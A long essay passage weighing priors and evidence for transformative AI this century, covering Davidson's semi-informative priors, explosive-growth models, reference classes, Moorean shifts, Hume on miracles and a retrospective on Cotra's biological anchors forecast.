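MacAskill objects that the result of Ord's method depends heavily on what gets counted. He also argues that the method would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago, because it gives the first period an even chance of containing the event. He adds that it treats "most influential" differently from "funniest" or "most beautiful", for which nobody would favour early people. He would rather start with equal chances and treat the reasons for early influence as evidence.

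His strongest evidence is economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth as fast as ours can therefore last for only a small part of a long future. If the most influential time has at least a 10% chance of falling in a period of fast growth, it has at least a 10% chance of falling in the 10,000 years around us. Spreading that chance evenly over those 100 centuries gives each one a probability of at least 1 in 1,000.

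Karnofsky gets the same number in a different way. He thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that people will launch a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years, which works out to 1 in 1,000 per century. So the one-in-a-million-trillion prior no longer applies once we account for the most basic facts about the present. In the 2019 post, MacAskill put his own credence in this being the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, and called the range "very made-up and very unstable". The remaining disagreement is over a factor of 200 or less.

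Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, makes a different objection. MacAskill assumes that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy, but Parfit meant a time when survival is in doubt. If the number of people to come is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N over the possible values of N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. N, counted in millions, would be 7,700 in that case, so the prior that we are among the million most influential people from now on is at least 0.1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's lowest figure.

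The correction is sound, but it supports only some views on which this century is special. It raises the probability entirely because there may be nobody after us, in which case there is little competition for influence. It doesn't support the idea that people this century will found a galactic civilisation.

These arguments are also only indirectly about whether transformative AI will arrive. MacAskill measures influence by how much good a person can do with a given amount of money or effort, because he wants to know whether altruists should spend now or save. AI could transform the world in 2060 even if people alive today have little power to steer it.

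Karnofsky gives at least a one-in-four chance that transformative AI, if it arrives this century, leads to a galaxy-wide civilisation. A reader who accepts that figure but sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an outcome begins this century can't consistently put transformative AI by 2100 above 0.4%. The reader could instead reject the one-in-four figure and keep a high probability for the AI. That seems the better choice, because the 1 in 1,000 prior was about centuries that decide the fate of the galaxy, and the steps from transformative AI to a galaxy-wide civilisation are the most speculative part of his case.

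### The other views are strange too

Karnofsky replies that the slower and the sceptical views of humanity's future are strange too. His reply depends on the observations that settling other star systems looks feasible and that the galaxy looks empty. Together these raise the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody else has expanded across the galaxy if doing so is feasible.

Karnofsky thinks the best available explanation is that intelligent life is extremely rare, so our species has already taken the hardest steps towards a galactic civilisation. This would put us very early in the history of a very unusual star. He says signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy would be strong evidence against his view, because whatever had stopped other species from expanding would probably stop us too.

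Some of the sceptical alternatives are less strange than he suggests. For example, it wouldn't take hidden aliens or a new law of physics for nobody to want to settle the galaxy, or for those who don't want to settle it to stop those who do, which are both possibilities he lists.

Suppose a reader accepts the whole argument and becomes certain that people will launch a galactic civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years. With no idea which century it will be, the reader should give each of the 1,000 centuries a probability of 1 in 1,000. For someone who started at 1 in 10 million, accepting the argument makes the probability 10,000 times higher.

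People would see an empty galaxy and a young civilisation now whether expansion across the galaxy starts this century or in the year 40,000. The Bayes factor between these two possibilities is 1, so the observation favours neither. Karnofsky concedes that the slower view lacks "the same urgency for our generation". Choosing between early centuries requires evidence about the technology.

### Counting the years of effort

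People began trying to build thinking machines at a fairly definite date, which makes a better comparison possible. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Each year this person hears only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson asks what this person should believe in 2021.

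He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out for a puzzle about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Let p be the unknown chance of success in any one year. Laplace treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally probable at the start. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n failures Bayes' rule gives the different values of p this density:

(n + 1)(1 − p)^n

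The chance that the next m years also fail is (1 − p)^m, averaged over that density:

∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success within m more years:

m/(n + m + 1)

By the end of 2020, attempts to build AGI had failed for 64 years. The chance of AGI is then 16/81, or about 20%, by the end of 2036; 40/105, or 38%, by 2060; and 80/145, or 55%, by 2100. The calculation uses no information about computers, yet its figure for 2100 is not far below Karnofsky's two thirds.

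That should make people suspicious of the rule, and Davidson shows what is wrong with it. With n = 0 and m = 1, it gives AI researchers a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance of succeeding in their first ten, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. The chance for the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

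His solution is to choose a sensible chance for the first year and keep the rest of the method. Laplace's rule works as if people had already seen one success and one failure before they began. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success and adds more imaginary failures. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, the chance of success within m years after n failures becomes:

m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is 1 in 300, which gives about a 25% chance of AGI in the first hundred years of research. By the end of 2036 the chance is 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%. By 2100 it is 80/443, or 18%.

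Davidson's overall estimates are somewhat higher because he also measures effort in researcher-years and computing power, not only in calendar years. The number of AI researchers and the computing power they use have both grown quickly, so the next few years may add a lot of effort compared with the total so far. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 8% when effort is measured in researcher-years and about 15% when it is measured in computing power. Davidson gives each of the three measures a starting weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then reduces the weight of the versions under which success by 2020 was most likely.

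| By the end of | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 | Davidson's overall estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Bayes factor from Davidson's to Karnofsky's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 20% | 4.2% | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 38% | 9.9% | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 55% | 18% | 20% | about 67% | about 8 |

So the evidence about AI itself needs a Bayes factor of about 8 to justify a two-thirds probability of transformative AI by 2100, compared with 200 or more for the claim that this is the most important century. The factor needed may be a little below 8, because Davidson is forecasting AGI and some less general systems could also transform the world.

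The record of failure lowers the probability of AGI less than people think. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, sixty-four years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. That record can't justify a 1% chance of AGI by 2100 on its own. To get 1% from this formula, someone would need to start with a first-year chance of about 1 in 7,900. That means believing in 1956, before any attempts had failed, that AGI had an even chance of taking nearly 8,000 years or more.

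A critic might object that the chance of success in 1956 is meaningless, since nobody had any idea how to proceed. Davidson tested versions of the model in which researchers must complete several separate steps, so the chance of success starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. After about fifty years, these versions agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two, as long as both gave the same chance for the first hundred years. With 100 steps, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9% because the model moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

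The more serious limitation is that the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. The isolated forecaster has never seen one and knows only that nobody has built AGI yet. If Davidson adds the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, regardless of what AI systems learned to do in the meantime. The result is fine as a prior, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

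### Two hundred steady years or ten thousand accelerating ones

The history of the world economy seems to support a much lower prior. Output has grown by a few percent a year for more than two hundred years. Transformative AI of the type Karnofsky describes would bring "explosive growth", which the research he relies on defines as more than 30% a year, a rate the world economy has never come near. At 30% a year the economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

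Karnofsky replies that the steady period is short, and that the last two hundred years could be a "blip" in a longer acceleration. Over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. His colleague David Roodman modeled the whole record, and projecting the model forward gives explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

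Such a model gives a date because it assumes that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Suppose the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles. If one doubling takes 24 years, the next takes about 12, then 6, then 3, and so on. All the doublings together take no more than 48 years, by which time output is infinite on paper. Any model in which bigger economies keep growing faster contains an explosion like this, and the data only determine when it happens.

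Researchers disagree about whether the data support that assumption. Growth may have accelerated smoothly, or history may consist of a few very different eras, each with faster growth than the last, which would leave no smooth curve to extend. Roodman warned that his model can't fully accommodate a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. He said readers should take the projection loosely, as making an upswing somewhat more plausible.

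Recent decades don't fit the accelerating pattern either. The world economy grew close to 6% a year in the mid-1960s and grows about 3% a year now, although it has doubled in size roughly three times since then. MacAskill cites research suggesting that growth is slowing in the most advanced economies, and that falling birth rates could slow it further or even turn it negative by the end of the century.

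Falling birth rates broke the old feedback loop between people, ideas and resources, so economic growth can accelerate again only if something else does the work of the missing people, and AI is the obvious candidate. A projection of explosive growth therefore already assumes much of the case for transformative AI and shouldn't count as independent support for it.

Economists also object that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. If machines take over 90% of all work at no cost and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, ten times as many people will be doing the work that limits output, so output can rise tenfold. If this takes thirty years, growth averages about 8% a year. With 99% of work automated, output can rise a hundredfold, or about 17% a year over the same period. Both rates would be astonishing, but they are well below 30%. By this calculation, explosive growth requires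 either nearly complete automation or a very fast transition. The calculation is crude because it assumes that people can't find ways around the slow tasks.

Davidson wrote a second report in 2021 on whether advanced AI could drive explosive growth. According to Karnofsky, he concluded that "the possibilities for long-run growth are wide open" and that both an explosion and stagnation are plausible. He found no good reason in economics to dismiss transformative AI this century. This is a useful answer to the claim that economic history rules out transformative AI, but it gives no reason to expect it.

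Two hundred years of steady economic growth is also weaker evidence against transformative AI than against explosive growth. It counts against transformative AI only to the extent that such AI would have to cause explosive growth, and a reader who expects slow tasks to hold growth back can doubt that it would. Karnofsky accepts that the lack of any speed-up in growth makes him sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. The lack of a speed-up is weaker evidence against transformative AI by 2100, since growth would have plenty of time to pick up.

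### Which comparison to trust

Any event belongs to many classes of events, which happen at different rates, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Transformative AI can be classed as a technology that a research field is trying to build, a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, or something people have long dreamed of, so its starting probability depends on the class we use.

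Davidson acknowledges that much depends on this. He used four reference classes to choose his first-year chance, and says that all the arguments are fairly weak. The last column below shows the results of putting his figures into the formula for calendar years, starting in 1956.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | 1 in 3,000 (lower bound) | 2.5% |
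| | 1 in 300 (conservative estimate) | 18% |
| | 1 in 50 (optimistic estimate) | 41% |
| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | at most 1 in 100, or at most 1 in 300 on a stricter view | at most 33%, or at most 18% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | at most 1 in 130 | at most 29% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1 in 170 | 26% |

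The more relevant classes tend to have worse data. The conjectures have the best data, since someone counted how long they took to solve, but Davidson considers them the least informative because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He thinks the first class is the most relevant, but his data for it was a list of eleven successful projects, with a median time of 75 years, and he had to make a rough correction for unlisted failures.

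His choices about the mathematics affect the result much less than the first-year chance does. For example, halving the number of imaginary successes lowers his central estimate for 2036 only from 7.3% to 6.6%. Varying the first-year chance across the range he gives for his favourite class moves the result for 2100 from 2.5% to 41%.

Even within one class, the starting probability depends on what people choose to count. Laplace's rule gives a 28% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if the count starts two hundred years ago, when steady growth began, and 0.8% if it starts ten thousand years ago, with farming. Davidson's third class assumes two transformative developments so far. Spread evenly over ten thousand years, two events would give a chance of about 1.6% for an eighty-year period. Davidson gets up to 29% because he ties the chance to each year's technological progress, which is far greater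 now. Ord similarly switched from counting centuries to counting people.

Counting progress or people seems better than counting years, since inventions come from people doing research. But that reasoning will also appeal to someone who wants a high prior. Davidson's reviewers suggested a reference class that suits sceptics better, made up of very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheaply turning lead into gold and flying to the moon. Of these, people have achieved only the flight to the moon.

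Karnofsky objects that many sceptical comparisons are too general. Somebody presumably lives in the most important century, and it is dangerous to reason in a way that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. This is a good objection to a prior so low that no realistic evidence could overcome it, such as one that requires a Bayes factor of 10 million, but not to a prior of 1 in 1,000, which strong evidence could overcome. A person without that evidence would be right to stay doubtful, even if they did live in the most important century.

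Someone who can't choose between reference classes can take a weighted average of their priors, which the higher prior then dominates. If a reader gives 90% weight to a prior of 1 in a million for the most important century and 10% to Ord's 1 in 20, the average is about 0.5%. That is five thousand times the lower prior, and it reduces the Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 6 to about 40. To keep a tiny prior, a person has to be almost certain that the class behind it is the right one. Averaging is easy to abuse, because anyone can raise the result by adding a class with a high prior, so the weights need reasons that don't depend on the result.

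For the narrower claim that transformative AI arrives by 2100, the most relevant reference class is technology that researchers are actually trying to build. Davidson's low and high estimates of 5% and 35% seem a fair range for a prior. Reaching Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds requires a Bayes factor of about 4 from a 35% prior and 38 from a 5% prior. A reader who starts at 5% can therefore accept his estimate only if fewer than one in 38 false claims of this kind would have an equally strong case behind them.

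## How far to trust an argument that looks sound but ends somewhere strange

The case for transformative AI consists mostly of arguments, and few readers can check every step. Many readers find no mistake but still feel sure there must be one.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Someone who finds no gap in an argument but can't believe the conclusion can either accept it anyway or decide that a premise must be false. If they reject a premise because the conclusion is less credible than the premises, philosophers call this a Moorean shift, after G. E. Moore.

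### Moore's hand

A sceptic argues that you could be dreaming, that you know nothing about the world unless you can rule this out, and that you therefore don't know you have hands. Moore answered doubts of this kind in a 1939 lecture by holding up his hands. He was more certain of them than of anything in the sceptic's argument, so he concluded that the argument contained a mistake, whether or not he could find it.

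The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, defends rejecting an argument because its conclusion is implausible, even though this can look like cheating. He argues that the more credible a claim is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound. A person can find each premise plausible and then reasonably stop believing that all of them are true after seeing what they imply, because what the person already knows is also evidence and it would be irrational to ignore it.

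The obvious worry is that anyone could protect any belief this way. Kelly answers with two stories. In one, you toss a coin many times, get about as many heads as tails, and come to know that it is fair. Then it starts landing heads every time. It would be dogmatic to conclude that the new tosses must be misleading because the coin is fair. If the chance that somebody had swapped in a two-headed coin was one in a million, twenty heads in a row would raise it to about a half.

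In the other story, Kelly's family keeps getting letters for a Frederick Jacobs, whom none of them has met. A stranger who looked in the mailbox would have some reason to think Jacobs lives in the house. Kelly can throw the letters away because he still knows who lives there, whereas the person tossing the coin no longer knows that it is fair after a long run of heads.

The shift is legitimate when a belief has independent support that still outweighs the argument's premises after you have considered the argument. If the person has merely always assumed the belief, the shift protects a prejudice. Kelly admits that a prejudice can feel exactly like knowledge to the person who holds it.

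His later paper *Following the Argument Where It Leads* suggests a way to tell them apart. Kelly proposes that following an argument involves "modalized reasonableness", which means, roughly, that you would also have responded reasonably if the evidence and arguments had been different. Someone who calls the AI forecast incredible can ask what evidence would have changed their mind, and if nothing would have, they aren't weighing the argument.

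People have sometimes been right to reject an argument they couldn't fault. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Many geologists thought the rocks needed far longer, based on their own evidence about how slowly rocks form. They were right that the Earth was older, though they couldn't have known about radioactive heating, which Kelvin's calculation left out.

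### Whether anyone knows that 2100 will be ordinary

G. E. Moore knew he had hands because he could see them and had used them all his life. Nobody has that kind of evidence that transformative AI won't arrive by 2100.

Kelly accepts that much of what passes for common sense changes over time, but he thinks a "Hard Core" of beliefs does not, including the belief that many people have lived on the Earth. The belief that the world in 2100 will be much like ours with better gadgets doesn't belong to that core, since someone in 1700 would have had little reason to expect better gadgets.

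A low starting probability still counts against an argument, but it has to be very low to justify a Moorean shift on its own. Comparing AI with other research efforts gave a range of 5% to 35%, which is far too high for that. The shift is more convincing against the claim that a galaxy-wide civilisation will begin this century, for which 1 in 1,000 seemed a reasonable starting probability.

Karnofsky admits at the outset that his thesis sounds wacky, which makes it awkward to raise that as an objection. Kelly describes the same effect at philosophy lectures. If a speaker hands out a list headed "Some Surprising Consequences of My Theory", it seems rude to cite the list as a refutation, but if someone in the audience discovers the same consequences, many people there will think the theory has been refuted. The consequences are the same either way and should count equally, so Karnofsky's candour,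 though it speaks well of him, doesn't make his thesis any less strange.

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, David Hume considered a similar problem, when to believe a report of a miracle. He compared how improbable the event was with how improbable it was that the witness was wrong, and resolved to "always reject the greater miracle." If a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, and independent witnesses would each report it falsely one time in a thousand, the first witness raises the probability to about one in a thousand, the second to about a half, and the third to 99.9%.

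The philosopher of science John Earman finds in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* that Bayesian reasoning doesn't support the view some readers attribute to Hume, that no testimony could ever establish a miracle. The example above depends on the witnesses being independent, because three people repeating the same rumour provide little more evidence than one.

Hume was also writing specifically about miracles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition of a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature", and he thought experience had established those laws as firmly as it can establish anything. Transformative AI would be unprecedented, as every new technology is, but it would violate no known law of nature.

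His rule favours the sceptic less than it may seem to, because a forecast can be mistaken and the upheaval in human history it predicts can still happen. Under the rule, a reader who had to choose between the two should choose the mistake, since a mistake in a long-range forecast is no miracle. But if a witness invented a miracle, there is usually no other reason to believe in it, whereas transformative AI could arrive this century even if every published argument for it contains an error.

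### What to believe if the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this situation. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument about it is sound. A report can only give the probability of X if its own argument is sound. The probability that a reader wants is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The overall estimate is the argument's answer multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus what you would believe if it were unsound multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

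They developed the formula for disasters that experts consider almost impossible. If the probability of a catastrophe in a report is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million. The possible flaw contributes about a thousand times as much risk as the report's own estimate.

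They say that correcting for possible flaws in an argument hardly matters when the argument gives a moderate probability, since the correction might change 10% to 10.001%. That holds only if the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. An argument about the whole of this century is much more likely to be flawed than a calculation in physics, so for AI the correction can be large even though the probabilities are moderate.

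For illustration, take an argument that gives a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and a reader who thinks it has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, the reader would fall back on 20%, which is about what Davidson gets from the record of research efforts. Then:

P(X) = 0.70 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.45

If the argument has only a 20% chance of being sound, the answer is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.30. The table gives the result for other levels of trust and for both ends of the 5% to 35% range.

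| Chance that the argument is sound | Result if the reader would otherwise believe 5% | Result if 20% | Result if 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 38% | 45% | 53% |
| 20% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Doubt about an argument should move the reader towards the probability they would have given its conclusion without it, which need not be zero. People often miss this when they find a hole in a forecast and conclude that the event won't happen. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's report calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". The critic shows that a model could be wrong, says that everything is therefore uncertain, and goes on believing that nothing unusual will happen.

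The formula also shows how confident someone must be to make the Moorean shift. P(X) can't be lower than P(X|A) × P(A). If sound, this argument makes transformative AI 70% likely, so someone who gives transformative AI a 1% chance can give the argument at most a 1/70 chance of being sound, or about 1.4%. They must be more than 98% sure that it contains a serious flaw. Moore could be that sure about the sceptic's argument, but a critic of an AI forecast would need to identify the flaw or have very strong evidence against the forecast.

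P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part of the formula to estimate, isn't always equal to the prior. An argument's failure can count against its conclusion if somebody should have found a good argument by now. A flaw can also mean that the argument understated its conclusion. In 2005, five years after a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York began running, two researchers found a gap in the reasoning behind its safety report. The report had relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk even lower than an influential earlier estimate had.

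### Counting the strangeness twice

A reader can legitimately give a strange conclusion less credence, either because its prior is low or because its strangeness makes the argument less likely to be sound, as Kelly argues. But a reader who has already accounted for the strangeness may mistakenly lower their credence again for the same reason.

Suppose a reader would give the conclusion a 20% chance without the argument and a 70% chance if the argument were sound. On technical grounds, the reader would give the argument a 50% chance of being sound, but lowers that to 20% because the conclusion is so strange. The probability of the conclusion then falls from 45% to 30%. Next, the reader remembers that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence and halves the 30% to 15%. This is below the original 20%, so an argument that might be sound has made the reader less confident in its conclusion.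 Such a result is a good sign that the reader has counted the strangeness twice, unless the argument is so poor that it is evidence against its conclusion.

A longer list of odd consequences can have the same effect. Kelly points out that if a theory implies there are no twenty-dollar bills, the fact that it also implies there are no ten-dollar bills is hardly a further objection. Digital people, an economy that doubles every year and settlements across the galaxy all depend on the assumption that machines take over research. A reader who has already lowered their confidence in that assumption because of where it leads shouldn't lower it again for each item on the list.

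### Where biological anchors went wrong

Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in three ways. The background theory can be inadequate, as Kelvin's was because he didn't know about radioactivity. The model can leave out something important or use a wrong value. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Someone can also make a mistake in the calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

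Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is now old enough to examine this way. She estimated the computation needed for human-level AI by averaging five guesses, giving more weight to the plausible ones. Most of the guesses were based on the brain, and one was based on all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She measured progress towards human-level AI in "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it.

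The theory behind this was that AI would improve fairly steadily as people used more computation. According to Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, the theory has held up well. Yudkowsky had objected that some new approach would make the whole calculation irrelevant. The retrospective identifies only one relevant break since 2020, the shift to letting models do much more computation while answering a question, and treats it as too small to vindicate him. A critic could reasonably count that shift as the sort of new approach he meant.

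Cotra's model failed on one number, the rate at which better algorithms would reduce the computation required. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems, which found that the requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress, near 30% a year, because nobody could yet practise on a transformative system. The actual figure for leading AI systems has been about 200% a year. She had warned readers that she spent the least time on this part.

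Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected about 3.6-fold. The error matters so much because growth compounds. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the rate she expected and about 12 at the actual rate.

Nobody seems to have found an important mistake in the calculation itself. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, and it gave a date of 2030. By the beginning of 2026, the dates forecasters considered most likely were so early that the original model had given them less than a 10% chance. One critic, Marius Hobbhahn, had said the original was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities instead of ranges.

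Anyone who called the argument unsound in 2020 was right, but its flaw made transformative AI look further away than it was. A critic who knew that the estimate of algorithmic progress was flimsy, but not whether it was too high or too low, would have had no reason to lower the probability of transformative AI by 2100.

AI forecasts can also err by predicting dates that are too early. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new version of a model that had predicted very early dates. Its central date for AI that can do all of an AI project's coding is 3 to 5 years later than the old model's, and most of the change came from improvements to the model, not from new data about AI. One of the forecasters behind it thinks even the new version needs adjusting. He moved his own central date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage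 of data, and the date by which he is 90% confident such AI will exist from 2062 to 2085.

A forecaster who makes that adjustment is applying the formula mentally. The adjustment also shows why a claim about 2100 is more reliable than a claim about a particular decade. An error of ten or twenty years ruins a forecast for 2032, but it may barely affect the probability that something happens by 2100.

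### Long chains of premises

Karnofsky got his one in six by multiplying three probabilities. Critics sometimes break a forecast into many more steps and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny number. The method is correct if the probability for each step assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, but that is hard to do honestly, and the result can be too high or too low.

People underestimate the chance that every step in an argument holds when they judge each step separately and ignore how success at one affects the others. Five steps with an 80% chance each give about 33%. If success at the first step raises the chance of each later one to 95%, the answer is 65%. Steps in a technological forecast are often linked like this, because whatever makes one succeed, such as a lot of money or a good basic idea, also helps with the rest.

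People also dislike calling anything 99% certain, so they can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Twenty steps at 90% each give only a 12% chance. A chain of steps also describes only one route to the event. Yudkowsky argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra expected, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would otherwise have decades to find better ones. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance, there is a 55% chance that at least one works.

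The answer comes out too high when people are slightly overconfident at every step. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, but if the right figure for each is only 80%, the answer should be 11%. The list may also leave out a step because nobody has thought of it, or because everyone assumes it will happen without any effort.

It helps to estimate the conclusion's probability directly and compare it with the product of the probabilities of the argument's steps. If someone's steps multiply to 2%, but they would pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, the price implies a probability of at least 20%. At least one of those estimates is wrong, and it could be either one.

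### Thorstad's objection

A reader who doubts a conclusion has a much stronger case if they can name the premise that fails. The philosopher David Thorstad tries to do this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems that can improve themselves would set off accelerating growth in machine intelligence, until they were far more intelligent than any human.

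Thorstad thinks the people who predict this haven't given nearly enough evidence for such an unusual pattern of growth. Good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. Progress that depends on many things slows to the pace of the slowest. Chips and power supplies run into physical limits. Machines have often needed exponentially more computing power to make steady gains at a task, as in chess, so fast growth in the inputs needn't mean fast growth in intelligence.

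The usual reply to the point about ideas is that the supply of researchers would grow too, since AI systems would be doing the research. In a simple hypothetical case, AI systems do twice as much research per month each time their ability doubles. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long. The doublings keep getting faster, and all the later ones together take only three times as long as the first. But if each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows.

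Ideas can therefore get harder to find without stopping an explosion, as long as they don't get harder too quickly. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the speed of self-improvement depends largely on whether AIs get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Its simulations range from a leap to superintelligence within months to an explosion that fizzles out. The forecaster who moved his dates later gives a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of fully automated coding, and 60% within three years. Thorstad is right that nobody has established the hypothesis, but his reasons don't show that it is very improbable. To find out how likely it is, someone would have to measure how quickly the research gets harder.

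A reader who already gives explosive growth a low prior has accounted for Thorstad's argument that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and should judge his other reasons on their own.

Even if Thorstad is entirely right, most of the case for transformative AI by 2100 still holds, because AI could take over most jobs at a fairly ordinary pace. A reader who agrees with him would mainly have reason to be less confident in the later steps of Karnofsky's argument, about what happens after the technology arrives. They would also have reason to lower the probability of its arrival by 2100 somewhat, because rapid self-improvement is one way it could come sooner.

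### Several reports from one funder

Karnofsky draws on separate reports by Cotra, Roodman and Davidson, so he can answer doubts about any one argument by pointing to the others. Ord and colleagues agree that extra arguments help, as long as they are independent.

A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how to back up an argument in case it is wrong. Some people feared that the collider could make black holes that would swallow the Earth. The study argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, and natural collisions would already have made similar ones that got stuck in the Earth and did no harm. If that was wrong too, any black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

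We can calculate the value of independence between arguments. Suppose there are three arguments for transformative AI, each with a 50% chance of being flawed. Any one sound argument justifies a 70% probability of transformative AI this century, and the reader falls back to 20%, as before, if all three fail.

| How the flaws are related | Chance that all three arguments are flawed | Resulting credence |
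|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 64% |
| A one in four chance of a flaw that all three share | 28% | 56% |
| All three stand or fall together | 50% | 45% |

In the last row, the second and third arguments add nothing.

All of these reports on AI came out of Open Philanthropy, which had a strong interest in AI and decided which questions were worth years of work. The researchers were colleagues who read one another's drafts, so a mistake that seemed natural to the group could easily get past all of them. That doesn't make the reports wrong, and the foundation didn't publish only what supported its worries, since Davidson's estimate from research effort is far below Karnofsky's.

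Some of the later models also share parts with the earlier ones. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, both Davidson's later model and one from the research group Epoch AI used the biological anchors method to set how much computation human-level AI would need. If that method is badly wrong, all three are wrong on this point, so their agreement about it is only about as much evidence as one report.

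A reader who worries that the estimates share mistakes has some reason to stay closer to 18% by 2100, the figure Davidson's method gives from calendar years alone, because it depends least on the other estimates.

### When a reader can't judge the arguments

In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around collisions and near misses between planets, and finding him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He concluded that a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything about ancient history, so it was safer not to let such arguments persuade him at all.

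This is sound Bayesian reasoning. If false theories would convince you as often as true ones, being convinced by a theory has a Bayes factor of 1 and shouldn't change your confidence in it. Alexander applies the policy mainly to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for misleading arguments.

Arguments about the long-range future of AI are long and polished, able people disagree about them, and most readers can't tell whether a brain is a fair guide to what a computer needs. A reader who has been talked into several grand theories before should probably discount these arguments more heavily than a reader who hasn't.

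But the policy applies to arguments, and parts of this case have produced predictions that anyone can compare with events. Kelly thinks this is how science overturns common sense when philosophy mostly can't. A theory that seems nearly impossible can become probable if it correctly predicts something nobody else expected. Someone who can't judge Cotra's reasoning can still see that AI kept improving as companies used more computation, and faster than she predicted. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that her January 2026 forecasts about software engineering already felt "much too conservative", ten months before they were due. These results support the claim that AI is advancing quickly, but they are very little evidence for the claims about galaxies.

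Learned helplessness does not lead to a low probability either. A reader who ignores every argument for transformative AI is left with their starting probability, and they still need a reason to choose 20% over 1%.

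## What suspending disbelief does to judgement

The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge introduced the phrase "willing suspension of disbelief" in *Biographia Literaria* (1817) to explain how he had tried to make readers accept supernatural characters. He wrote that the suspension lasts "for the moment". A reader of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner* accepts a ship crewed by dead men until the poem ends, but doesn't come away believing that such ships exist.

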